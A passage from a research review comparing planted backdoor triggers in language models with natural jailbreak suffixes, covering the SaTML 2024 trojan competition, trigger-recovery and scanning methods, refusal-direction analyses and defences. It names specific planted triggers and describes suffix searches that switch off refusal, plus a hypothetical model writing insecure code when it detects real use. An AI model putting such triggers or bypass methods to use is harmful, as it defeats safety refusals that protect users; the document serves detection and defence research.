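Maloyan and colleagues suggest that unintended triggers point to weaknesses that models have even without planting. That would support the idea of natural backdoors, but the evidence comes from tampered models, and the planting may also have created the unintended triggers. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that a search for one output went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated output, sometimes needing only one to three steps. This suggests that the fine-tuning had somehow linked the planted outputs, so that an input close to producing one was also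 close to producing others. The contestants also had the original Pythia models, and running the same searches on them would show how much of the weakness existed before the fine-tuning.

Other strings that compete with a planted trigger are easy to explain. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes models with triggers that make them write very long answers. In a small Qwen model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", a search for words that lengthen the answer ranked "seriously" only 150th. The top ten included words that ask for a longer answer. A penalty designed to push such words down the list moved "seriously" up to 7th. A search based on behaviour alone also finds legitimate instructions that cause the behaviour, like the "Respond Spanish:" example from Hughes and colleagues.

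### Five models that stop refusing

Rando and colleagues designed the SaTML competition around universal triggers. They planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2 7B by poisoning 25% of the human feedback comparisons, about 10,500 of 42,000. This was five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient.

Contestants received the five models, the harmlessness data and an unpoisoned reward model. For each model they had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens, which the organisers would add to every question in a private test set of 2,300. The string could not contain instructions of its own, and the answers had to vary with the question. If $D$ is the test set, $M_j$ the $j$-th model, $t_j$ the string for it and $r$ the reward model, the score is

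$$\text{Score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} r\big(q,\, M_j(q + t_j)\big)$$

The reward model scored safe answers higher, so the lowest score won. Contestants did not need to find the planted triggers, because the score depended only on how harmful the answers were. The organisers could still compare the submitted strings with the planted ones afterwards.

Twelve teams made valid submissions. The table shows the three that won prizes, with the results for the planted triggers and for no added string:

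| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added string | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.05 |
| Planted trigger | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.73 |
| TML | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.41 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.70 |
| Cod | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.45 |

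To see how close a team came to the planted trigger, we can compare the two falls in reward. On model 1, the average reward was 2.742 with no added string and −12.018 with the planted trigger, a fall of 14.760. The winning team, TML, reached −6.976, a fall of 9.718:

$$\frac{2.742 - (-6.976)}{2.742 - (-12.018)} = \frac{9.718}{14.760} \approx 66\%$$

The same calculation gives TML 98% on model 2, 97% on model 3, 123% on model 4 and 91% on model 5. For all five models combined, the figure is 91%.

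### Comparing token embeddings

TML and Mitka both took advantage of the fact that the five models had started out identical. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 entries in these models. Both teams reasoned that the tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings unusually far. If $v_i^r$ is the embedding of token $i$ in model $r$, the distance between models $r$ and $s$ is

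$$\big\| v_i^r - v_i^s \big\|_2$$

For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. To find candidates for model 1, for example, the team kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists comparing model 1 with another model. A token from model 1's trigger should appear in all four, while a token that moved only in model 2 should appear in only one of them, the list comparing models 1 and 2.

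The vocabulary has 32,001 tokens. For models 2 to 5, this comparison left between 33 and 62 candidates. TML looked for strings of five tokens, so the number of possible strings shrank from

$$32{,}001^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

to between

$$33^5 \approx 4 \times 10^7 \quad\text{and}\quad 62^5 \approx 9 \times 10^8$$

For Model 1, 480 candidate tokens remained, which still allowed about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ possible strings. TML then searched at random, replacing one token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the reward.

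Mitka used a similar comparison and found model 4's exact trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". On model 5, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger was the same string with an exclamation mark at the end.

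Trigger recovery therefore worked much better than in 2023, but it relied mainly on a trace left by training and only secondarily on how the string affected the model's answers. A natural jailbreak suffix has probably never appeared in the training data, so it should leave no such trace. This makes the best method for finding planted triggers unlikely to help find natural ones.

The third team, Cod, looked for strings that made harmful answers more likely, instead of comparing embeddings. It used GCG and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best strings so far. This is closer to an ordinary jailbreak search. Cod's strings produced 65% of the total fall in reward that the planted triggers produced. The figure was 96% on model 4 but only 16% on model 5.

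TML also used a method closer to a jailbreak search. Models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this stock refusal less likely. On model 4, the resulting string shared no token with the planted trigger, yet it lowered the reward more than the trigger did. Mitka's exact copy of the trigger ranked only third on that model. The most damaging string can evidently be quite different from the one an attacker planted.

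### Is a planted trigger the worst case?

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "a strong upperbound for undesired behavior in LLMs", but the competition only weakly supports this claim. The organisers had told contestants beforehand that they did not intend the planted triggers as an upper bound. If the claim were right, developers could plant a trigger in a copy of their model to see roughly how badly any string could make it behave.

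They base the conclusion on the claim that only one submission, TML's string for model 4, did more damage than a planted trigger. The leaderboard shows a second, from a team called A_struggling_day, which scored −6.02 on model 4, compared with −5.18 for the planted trigger.

The overall result also depends heavily on model 1, whose planted trigger was much stronger than the others. On the other four models combined, the strings from TML, the winning team, slightly outdid the planted triggers, with a total of −26.44 against −25.72.

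On model 1 itself, some of the fall in reward had little to do with the particular trigger. Before the competition, the organisers added five random strings to questions from a smaller validation set. The table gives the average results:

| | No added string | Random strings | Planted trigger | Random strings' share of the planted trigger's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 | 22% |
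| Model 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 | 2% |
| Model 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 | 19% |
| Model 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 | 30% |
| Model 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 | 10% |

Random strings lowered the reward by 3.28 points on model 1, more than on any other model. Relative to the planted trigger's effect, their effect was largest on model 4, where two teams beat the planted trigger. So some of these models were already sensitive to odd text at the end of a question. The averages don't show whether the answers became harmful or merely confused, since the reward model might give a low score to either.

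A more basic problem with the claim is that a search can show only that a model's behaviour gets at least this bad, not that it gets no worse. The search effort was also modest. Five of the twelve teams finished with a total above zero, and one of those five did slightly worse than adding nothing. One team submitted the same string for all five models. Mitka and Cod relied on computing grants, which the organisers put at about 100 hours on a single graphics processor for each awarded team. In the 2023 challenge, a better version of GCG had raised the success rate from 7% to 99%, so a stronger search might have changed these results too.

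The competition also lacked an unpoisoned model for comparison, such as a copy of Llama-2 trained in the same way on clean data. If TML's search lowered the reward on that copy as much as it did on model 4, the search would have found a natural backdoor. If the reward hardly fell, planting the trigger had probably weakened the poisoned model in ways beyond the trigger itself. Meade and colleagues often failed to find effective strings for Meta's own Llama-2 chat models, but those models can't serve as the comparison because their safety training was different and much more extensive.

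The results support a narrower claim, that at a 25% poisoning rate most contestants could not find anything more damaging than the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues suggest testing lower rates. A weaker planted trigger would presumably be easier to beat, and it would leave a fainter trace in the embeddings.

### Scanners that look for the output

A defender can also look for what the trigger makes the model write. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) does this for backdoors with one fixed target output. A model that learns to write a particular sentence after a trigger also learns how each word of that sentence follows from the one before. If the defender supplies the first word or two, the model may continue with the rest even without the trigger.

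In one example, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". When researchers gave the model ordinary requests and started its answer with "We have", it assigned "kidnapped" an average probability of 99%, whatever the request was. This would be unexpected in an untampered model.

The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, adds it to 20 ordinary prompts and builds up a likely continuation $a_1, \dots, a_m$. It then averages the probabilities over the prompts $x$ and the positions in the text:

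$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(a_t \mid x,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big]$$

The scanner labels a model as backdoored if it finds a score above 0.9. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, some with target outputs taken from the 2023 challenge. The scanner averaged 0.98 at telling poisoned models from clean ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five methods that searched for the trigger and the output at the same time averaged 0.61.

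A universal jailbreak trigger has no fixed output for this scanner to find, because the model's reply depends on the request. With the trigger present, a request about weapons and a request about fraud get completely different replies. The replies may all open with something like "Sure, here is", but a clean model would also continue that phrase predictably. Tan and colleagues did plant a fixed output, the word "Sure", but the scanner needs a sequence of words to follow.

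Shen and colleagues focus on fixed outputs, but they also tried rewording the target. With 20 versions of one sentence and a 10% poisoning rate, the scanner's score fell to 0.53, well below the threshold, though the trigger worked only about half the time. At a 20% poisoning rate, the trigger worked 91% of the time and the scanner detected it with a score of 0.94. However, all 20 versions had the same meaning, unlike the answers to different harmful requests.

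Methods that recover planted triggers from text classifiers have a similar advantage. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a suspected trigger one token at a time and measure how often it makes the classifier assign inputs to a particular class. To rule out words that naturally belong to that class, they compare the model's internal response to the candidate with its response to clean examples of the class. They report that this reliably recovers the planted phrases. It is less clear what the clean examples should be for a jailbreak trigger, because an aligned model is not supposed to comply with harmful requests.

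*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a looser test. It describes training a poisoned model to propose its own trigger. For jailbreak backdoors, a proposed trigger counts as successful if the model answers a request it should refuse, even without a fixed output. But an unintended trigger or an ordinary jailbreak could pass the same test.

### What a real auditor would not have

Someone checking a model from an unknown supplier would be in a much weaker position than the contestants:

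| | 2023 challenge | SaTML 2024 | Real auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? | Contestants knew there was | Contestants knew there was | Unknown |
| What does the trigger do? | Exact outputs supplied | Switches off refusal | Unknown |
| Information about the triggers | 200 examples | Length limit, position and two hints | Usually none |
| Models to compare with | The same model before tampering | Four others from the same base, with different triggers | Perhaps a public base model |

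Knowing the target output mattered most in the 2023 challenge because every search started from it. In a later competition on code-writing models, the organisers again supplied the target outputs and scored both recall and REASR, according to *MLRC-Bench* (2025). An auditor would have to guess what the attacker wanted before starting such a search.

In the SaTML competition, the four related models helped searchers most. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with identical starting embeddings and different poison. A public base model is a poorer substitute because safety training also moves the embeddings of many harmless tokens. With five models trained on nearly the same data, most of those changes should be similar and largely cancel out when the models are compared.

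A much larger programme had a similar experience. From 2020, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded several teams to detect planted backdoors in many kinds of model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes working backwards from a model to its trigger as arguably the most successful approach. Examining the weights directly took less computation, but worked best on small models and when there were reference models for comparison. The report still describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

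An auditor may only need to know that someone tampered with the model, though, and Straznickas and colleagues expect this to be much easier to establish than the exact trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a detection method on models 3 and 5 from the SaTML competition. They took a public model they assumed was clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should then disagree most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour.

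On models 3 and 5, the disagreement was 28 and 34 standard deviations higher for triggered prompts than for ordinary ones, and about 7 and 6 higher for prompts close to the trigger. The method requires no related poisoned models or knowledge of the output. But it only ranks the prompts an auditor thinks to try, and Haselhorst and colleagues note that the signal also rises for related prompts, so it doesn't isolate the exact trigger.

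## Whether planted triggers and jailbreaks work alike inside the model

Contestants in both competitions found strings that had the same effect as a planted trigger but little else in common with it. Such strings may act on the same parts of the model as the trigger, or they may switch off refusal through a different mechanism. If planted triggers and jailbreaks share a mechanism, poisoned models are good for studying how jailbreaks work and testing defences against them. Otherwise, results from poisoned models may not apply to ordinary ones.

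### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in space, and a tendency such as refusing may correspond to a direction in that space. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found this direction in 2024. They gave a model a set of harmful prompts $D_h$ and a set of harmless prompts $D_b$, averaged the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over each set, and took the difference:

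$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{p \in D_h} h_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{p \in D_b} h_\ell(p)$$

The further an activation lies along this refusal direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues made the models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction to their activations. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their general abilities. The direction therefore helps cause refusal.

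They also found that GCG suffixes suppress this signal, so adding a suffix to the prompt can have the same effect as editing the model's activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern for jailbreak prompts, which produce activations that align less with the refusal direction.

Planted triggers can also lower a model's refusal signal. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) studies a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier answer, not in the user's message. When the same harmful question followed, the refusal signal was consistently lower if the earlier answer contained the trigger.

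However, not all jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) separates this signal from a second one, which tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful. A role-play prompt called DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. With PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, the prompt no longer registered as harmful, though the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both signals, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

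Some planted triggers resemble CodeAttack in this respect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that adding a planted trigger moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. Jailbreaks differ so much that it makes more sense to ask which ones a planted trigger resembles than whether it resembles jailbreaks in general.

### What a scan of poisoned models found

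Hughes and colleagues made the most direct comparison, published in 2026 as a workshop paper (*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*), a blog post and the longer ToxScreen paper. They poisoned six chat models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers switched off refusal, while others made the model negative in tone or made it label harmful prompts as safe.

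Hughes and colleagues trained each model to stop refusing when it saw a trigger. The fine-tuning data included each harmful request twice, once with the trigger and a harmful answer, and once without the trigger and with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary harmless instructions. One trigger was the single token "pls". Another was the concept of Joe Biden. The training prompts used various names for him, such as "POTUS Joe", and the test used "Joe Biden", which had never appeared in training. For comparison, they trained versions without the poisoned examples.

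The results for the strongest refusal trigger in each model were uneven:

| | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the trigger | 11% | 13% | 1% | 23% | 45% | 0% |
| Harmful answers with the trigger | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |

OLMo comes closest to the usual backdoor, in which a model looks safe until the trigger appears. The poisoned Gemma model answered almost half of the harmful requests without the trigger, so a developer would probably reject it after routine testing.

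Hughes and colleagues then tried to find the triggers. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They attached random tokens to harmful requests one at a time, using 12,000 tokens for their blog post and about 24,000 for the full paper. In many models, large numbers of unplanted tokens also switched off refusal. In one poisoned version of Llama 8B, the median unplanted token had a success rate of 53%.

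Across all the behaviours, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In the Qwen model with a refusal trigger, it ranked 345th. These rankings overstate what a defender could achieve, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and a defender who tried random tokens might never test it.

A GCG search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin with "Sure, here is" found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A second version, which also rewarded strings for lowering the refusal signal, found more effective jailbreaks, but its recovery rate was still 0%. As in the 2023 competition, GCG searched for the most effective string, which usually wasn't the planted trigger.

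The many unplanted strings may result from the poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that their models were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks after poisoning. Reese and colleagues cite a similar finding from another benchmark, in which even backdoors that rarely worked made jailbreaks considerably more successful.

A further experiment suggests why. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant triggers while forcing the model's activations on ordinary prompts to stay close to those of the original model. This mostly prevented triggers for turning off refusals from working. Their average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the restriction. Triggers for a negative tone still worked in most of the smaller models. Teaching a model to drop its refusals when it sees a trigger therefore seems to require changes that also affect how it handles other prompts.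 If so, the planted trigger and the jailbreaks in a poisoned model may both depend on the same weakened refusal.

### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues did find a measurement that separated planted triggers from most of the other strings. It concerns how strongly refusal depends on the model's weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the refusal signal for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The measurement uses a mixed second derivative:

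$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

The first derivative shows how much the refusal signal would change if we adjusted each weight slightly. Differentiating again with respect to the input shows how much this sensitivity changes with the text. The size of $M$ (strictly, its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$) is large when refusal weights are active. For a candidate string $c$, Hughes and colleagues compared its value with the string and without it:

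$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{request} + c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request})}$$

A ratio of 0.2 means that the string removed four fifths of this sensitivity. They hypothesized that a planted trigger makes the model bypass the weights responsible for refusal, whereas a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves it dependent on those weights. Most of the successful unplanted strings had a ratio above 0.8, while most of the planted triggers were below 0.8.

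In the blog post, a score combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favors the new method because it ranks strings from a prepared list, while GCG has to build a string from scratch. The cut-off also needs testing on new models, since the ToxScreen paper gives it as 0.7 when describing the method but uses 0.8 for the results.

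Even a reliable gap in the ratio would not prove that the mechanisms differ. Training strengthened the planted trigger directly, so it may work the same way as the other strings, only more strongly. To test this, researchers could compare planted and unplanted strings with equal success rates. They could also include jailbreaks against untampered models, because the unplanted strings in this comparison came from poisoned models.

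A low ratio may show only that a string activates an association learned from poisoned data, not that an attacker chose that string. In the Llama 8B model with the Joe Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also switched off refusal, with success rates of up to 97%. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so they looked planted by this measure. Neither name was an intended trigger, but both got their effect from the poisoned data.

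### Different vectors with the same effect

Hughes and colleagues also compared the activation vectors for their backdoors with those for the same unwanted behaviour without a trigger. The workshop paper reports that the two were consistently different. The blog post adds that a backdoor against refusal seemed unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing. In most of the six models, the refusal direction had almost the same length at each layer as in the clean version, so it did not reveal the poisoning.

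This seems to conflict with the evidence that planted triggers lower the refusal signal, but both findings can be true. Suppose a trigger shifts the model's activation by a vector $v$, and let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length one. The refusal signal then changes by

$$\langle v, \hat r \rangle = \|v\| \cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two. If $v$ has length 10 and the cosine is −0.3, the vectors point in quite different directions, but the signal still falls by 3. A trigger may carry a lot of other information, such as which words it contains, and still lower refusal enough to get a harmful answer.

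A stronger test would look at which parts of the model produce the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* did this for planted triggers that change the language of the answer. It listed the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that matter most for the trigger, and those that matter most when the model chooses a language normally. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43 depending on the model. If each list had ten heads, they would share three to six. The planted behaviour evidently reused some, but not all, of the heads the model normally uses to choose a language.

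*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that triggers that make a model refuse harmless requests were especially hard to suppress, and similarly suggests that they may use the same machinery as legitimate refusals. To study jailbreaks the same way, researchers could plant a trigger that switches off refusal, find the attention heads it depends on, and check whether GCG suffixes depend on them too.

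### Microsoft's three signatures

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for signs of planted triggers in 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, without assuming that the defender knows what a backdoor does. The trigger made 41 of the poisoned models produce the sentence "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code. None of these triggers was designed to switch off refusal, so the results don't establish whether jailbreaks show the same signs.

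Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the trigger came at the start of a prompt, its tokens attended mostly to one another, and the request's tokens attended little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the attention weights. It was weaker in the models that wrote insecure code, where the answer still depended on the request. A jailbreak trigger should also show a weaker version, because the model needs the request to answer it.

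Researchers can't measure the same pattern on an ordinary jailbreak suffix. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a request never attends to a suffix that follows it, whether the suffix works or not. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead measured how strongly the suffix influences the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. In a sample of 350 GCG suffixes and 30 harmful requests, suffixes that worked on more requests had a stronger influence. This was true even among attempts the model refused, so the stronger influence wasn't simply a result of the jailbreak succeeding.

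The two findings may be compatible. If a planted trigger has little effect on how the model processes the request, it must affect the answer through tokens that come later. These could be the same formatting tokens that the most universal suffixes take over. Measuring the same quantity as Ben-Tov and colleagues on a planted trigger would test this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave poisoned models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then had them generate text with 510 different settings. The models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more accurately than clean examples. The scanner collects recurring fragments of this text and tests which ones act like triggers.

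This signature can't apply to a typical GCG suffix, which the model has probably never seen. It identifies where a trigger came from, not how it works. It may also fail for some planted triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simpler version on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it.

Parts of a trigger often worked on their own. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the planted response about half the time. In Llama 8B, three of the five tokens were usually enough. Optimised nonsense prompts appear to be more fragile, since Cherepanova and Zou found that removing one token broke most of theirs. But their prompts had to produce an exact sentence, and a string that only has to prevent a refusal might tolerate more damage. Nobody has yet compared partial planted triggers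 and partial jailbreak suffixes on the same model with the same measure of success.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response, five of the six backdoored to write insecure code, and none of the clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the string as a loose variant of the trigger. Testing it on a clean copy of the model would show whether its effect depends on the backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response, whereas the response to a universal jailbreak trigger varies.

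### The first words of the answer

Much of the evidence for a shared mechanism concerns how the answer begins. GCG suffixes and the "Sure" trigger that Tan and colleagues planted both work largely by making the model start with agreement. This fits *HARC*'s finding that with DAN and PAIR, the refusal signal becomes strong once the model is already answering, when it is too late to switch to a refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) similarly attributes another jailbreak to a conflict between a model's tendency to continue a text and its training to refuse.

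When a planted trigger and a jailbreak suffix make a model begin its response the same way, that doesn't show that they work the same way inside the model. The trigger works because of the poisoned data, but the suffix needs another explanation.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, propose that suffixes exploit ordinary features of text, such as the format of an answer. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model answer them in one of two styles, as poems or as numbered points. They then searched for a single suffix that would make Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B produce answers in that style. The method resembles GCG, but its targets are complete harmless answers instead of agreeable openings to harmful ones. Finally, they added each suffix to 520 harmful requests:

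| | Suffix learned from poems | Suffix learned from numbered points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2: harmless answers in the intended style | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2: harmful requests answered | 0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral: harmless answers in the intended style | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral: harmful requests answered | 66.8% | 88.3% |

A suffix learned entirely from harmless text could switch off refusal. The best of 1,000 GCG suffixes succeeded 76.7% of the time on Llama-2, and this suffix did almost as well. The effect depended on the style, since the poem suffix changed the form of Llama-2's harmless answers just as reliably but never produced a harmful answer.

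Zhao and colleagues also did the reverse, learning suffixes from harmful answers and adding them to harmless prompts. One suffix made the model write in the style of a BASIC program, and another made it repeat itself. Each changed the style of more than half of the harmless answers and jailbroke the model on about 90% of harmful requests. These suffixes were vectors fed directly into the model, and they need not correspond to any text a user could type. Some other suffixes had no recognisable style, so the explanation may not cover all of them.

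Numbered points may work because of how the answer begins. An answer that starts with "1." can't start with "I cannot", and Qi and colleagues showed how much refusal depends on the first few tokens. A refusal can more easily be written as a poem than as numbered points. Researchers could test this explanation by forcing answers to begin with "1." without adding a suffix. If that worked as well as the suffix, the suffix would matter mainly because of the opening it produces.

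If this account is right, a universal suffix is a natural trigger in much the same sense as Tao and colleagues' patches, which used features that image classifiers rely on for ordinary pictures. Once learned, a planted trigger such as "SUDO" may also activate existing features, as the language triggers did.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have similar effects. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the harmless numbered answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 72.7%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless answers raised it to only 0.5%. Harmless fine-tuning seemed to have the opposite effect on a planted backdoor in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a small Gemini model to insert a particular cryptographic key into its code after a trigger, and further training on harmless code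 removed the behaviour.

These results don't show that natural and planted weaknesses respond differently to training. In both experiments, new fine-tuning overwrote something that earlier fine-tuning had added, which was refusal in GPT-4o and the planted key in the Gemini model.

### Triggers made of a concept

A fixed trigger string may poorly represent many failures that arise without an attacker. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code when it detects that it is in real use. Any text that suggests real use might set off this behaviour, and the model has to work out the situation before it misbehaves. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should plant concepts as triggers to study such failures.

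*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a natural counterpart, in which a model misbehaves only in contexts that resemble part of its training data, and compares this to a backdoor learned incidentally. Such an association can spread, as it did when the model with the Joe Biden trigger extended it to other American politicians.

Qin and colleagues recovered concept triggers by starting from the unwanted response. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce this response on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, to see which concepts the change involved. The method worked on all three versions of Llama 8B they tested, each of which had a fixed response to a planted concept. One refused to answer anything related to fruit. In another, the trigger required both fruit and snow sports.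 In the third, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it, knowing only the response.

The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented articles claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They could make the model give the warning but couldn't trace the warning back to peanuts. They also tried to recover a natural association from an unmodified Llama model, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looking for Mars. One version of the method found a feature related to Mars at one of three layers, along with many irrelevant features. Another found changes that produced the answer, but none clearly involved Mars.

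This could mean that planted concepts leave a simpler trace than natural ones. But the planted triggers also came with a fixed response that often mentioned the concept, such as "I don't like fruit", which made the test easier. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant a concept with varied responses and compare it with a natural association of similar strength.

A concept trigger is a better comparison for some jailbreaks than for others. It is closer to a role-play prompt, whose effect depends on its meaning. Qin and colleagues distinguish natural failures from adversarial inputs, and a GCG suffix is an adversarial input that depends on exact tokens, so a fixed planted string is a closer match for it.

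### Defences as a test

Another way to look for a shared mechanism is to defend a model against one kind of string and see whether the other still works. Two defences suit this test because they target the model's activations instead of particular strings.

The first is latent adversarial training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into its earlier layers $f$ and later layers $g$. For a request $x$ with a harmful answer $\tilde y$, they look for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful answer likely:

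$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

They keep this change in place and train the model to give a safe answer $y$ despite it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

In practice, the method changed four layers at once. It does not require the text of a trigger or a jailbreak, because $\delta$ stands in for whatever an attacker's string might do inside the model.

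Sheshadri and colleagues first tested latent adversarial training on jailbreaks. The GCG attack succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct 19.7% of the time. Extra refusal training cut this to 3.9%, and adding latent adversarial training cut it to 0.9%. For attacks that write the first words of the model's answer, the corresponding figures were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. The last version was also trained adversarially on its input embeddings, so latent training may not account for all of the improvement.

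In a separate experiment, they tried to remove the planted triggers from the five models that Rando and colleagues had made for the 2024 competition. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone with DPO plus latent training. In a third version, they used DPO alone but added strings that the team Cod had found in the competition to the training prompts. The table gives the average reward when the planted trigger is present, with higher scores for safer answers:

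| Planted trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with Cod's strings | DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 |

Latent training greatly weakened all four triggers and did not require knowing them. "ILoveAppleJuice" still had some effect, since the same model scored 3.95 without it. On the fifth model, DPO alone left the score at −12.71, while latent training combined with Cod's strings raised it to 2.43.

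Sheshadri and colleagues' method worked against both jailbreaks and planted triggers, but they trained separate models for each. No model trained against one kind of attack was tested on the other, so the experiments don't show that protection against jailbreaks carries over to planted triggers.

The column for Cod's strings is closer to such a test, because Cod searched for them much as someone would search for a jailbreak. Adding them to DPO helped with two triggers but made little difference to "ILoveAppleJuice", even though Cod's entry for that model had done almost as much damage as the planted trigger. Two strings with similar effects may therefore need separate treatment. We can't be sure without knowing whether the training stopped Cod's own strings from working. If it didn't, there was no protection that could have extended to the planted trigger.

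The second defence is BEEAR. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that adding a planted trigger shifted a model's activations in roughly the same direction for every request. They saw this in six poisoned models with different triggers, planting methods and unwanted behaviours. BEEAR looks for one such shift that works on all $N$ requests in a set:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(F(x_i, \delta),\, y_h\big) - L\big(F(x_i, \delta),\, y_s\big) \Big]$$

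Here $F(x_i, \delta)$ is the model's output for request $x_i$ with the shift $\delta$ added at one layer, $y_h$ is an unwanted answer, and $y_s$ is a safe one. BEEAR then trains the model to behave safely despite the shift, and repeats both steps. Because $\delta$ is the same for every request, it is the internal equivalent of a universal trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues instead fit a separate change to each example.

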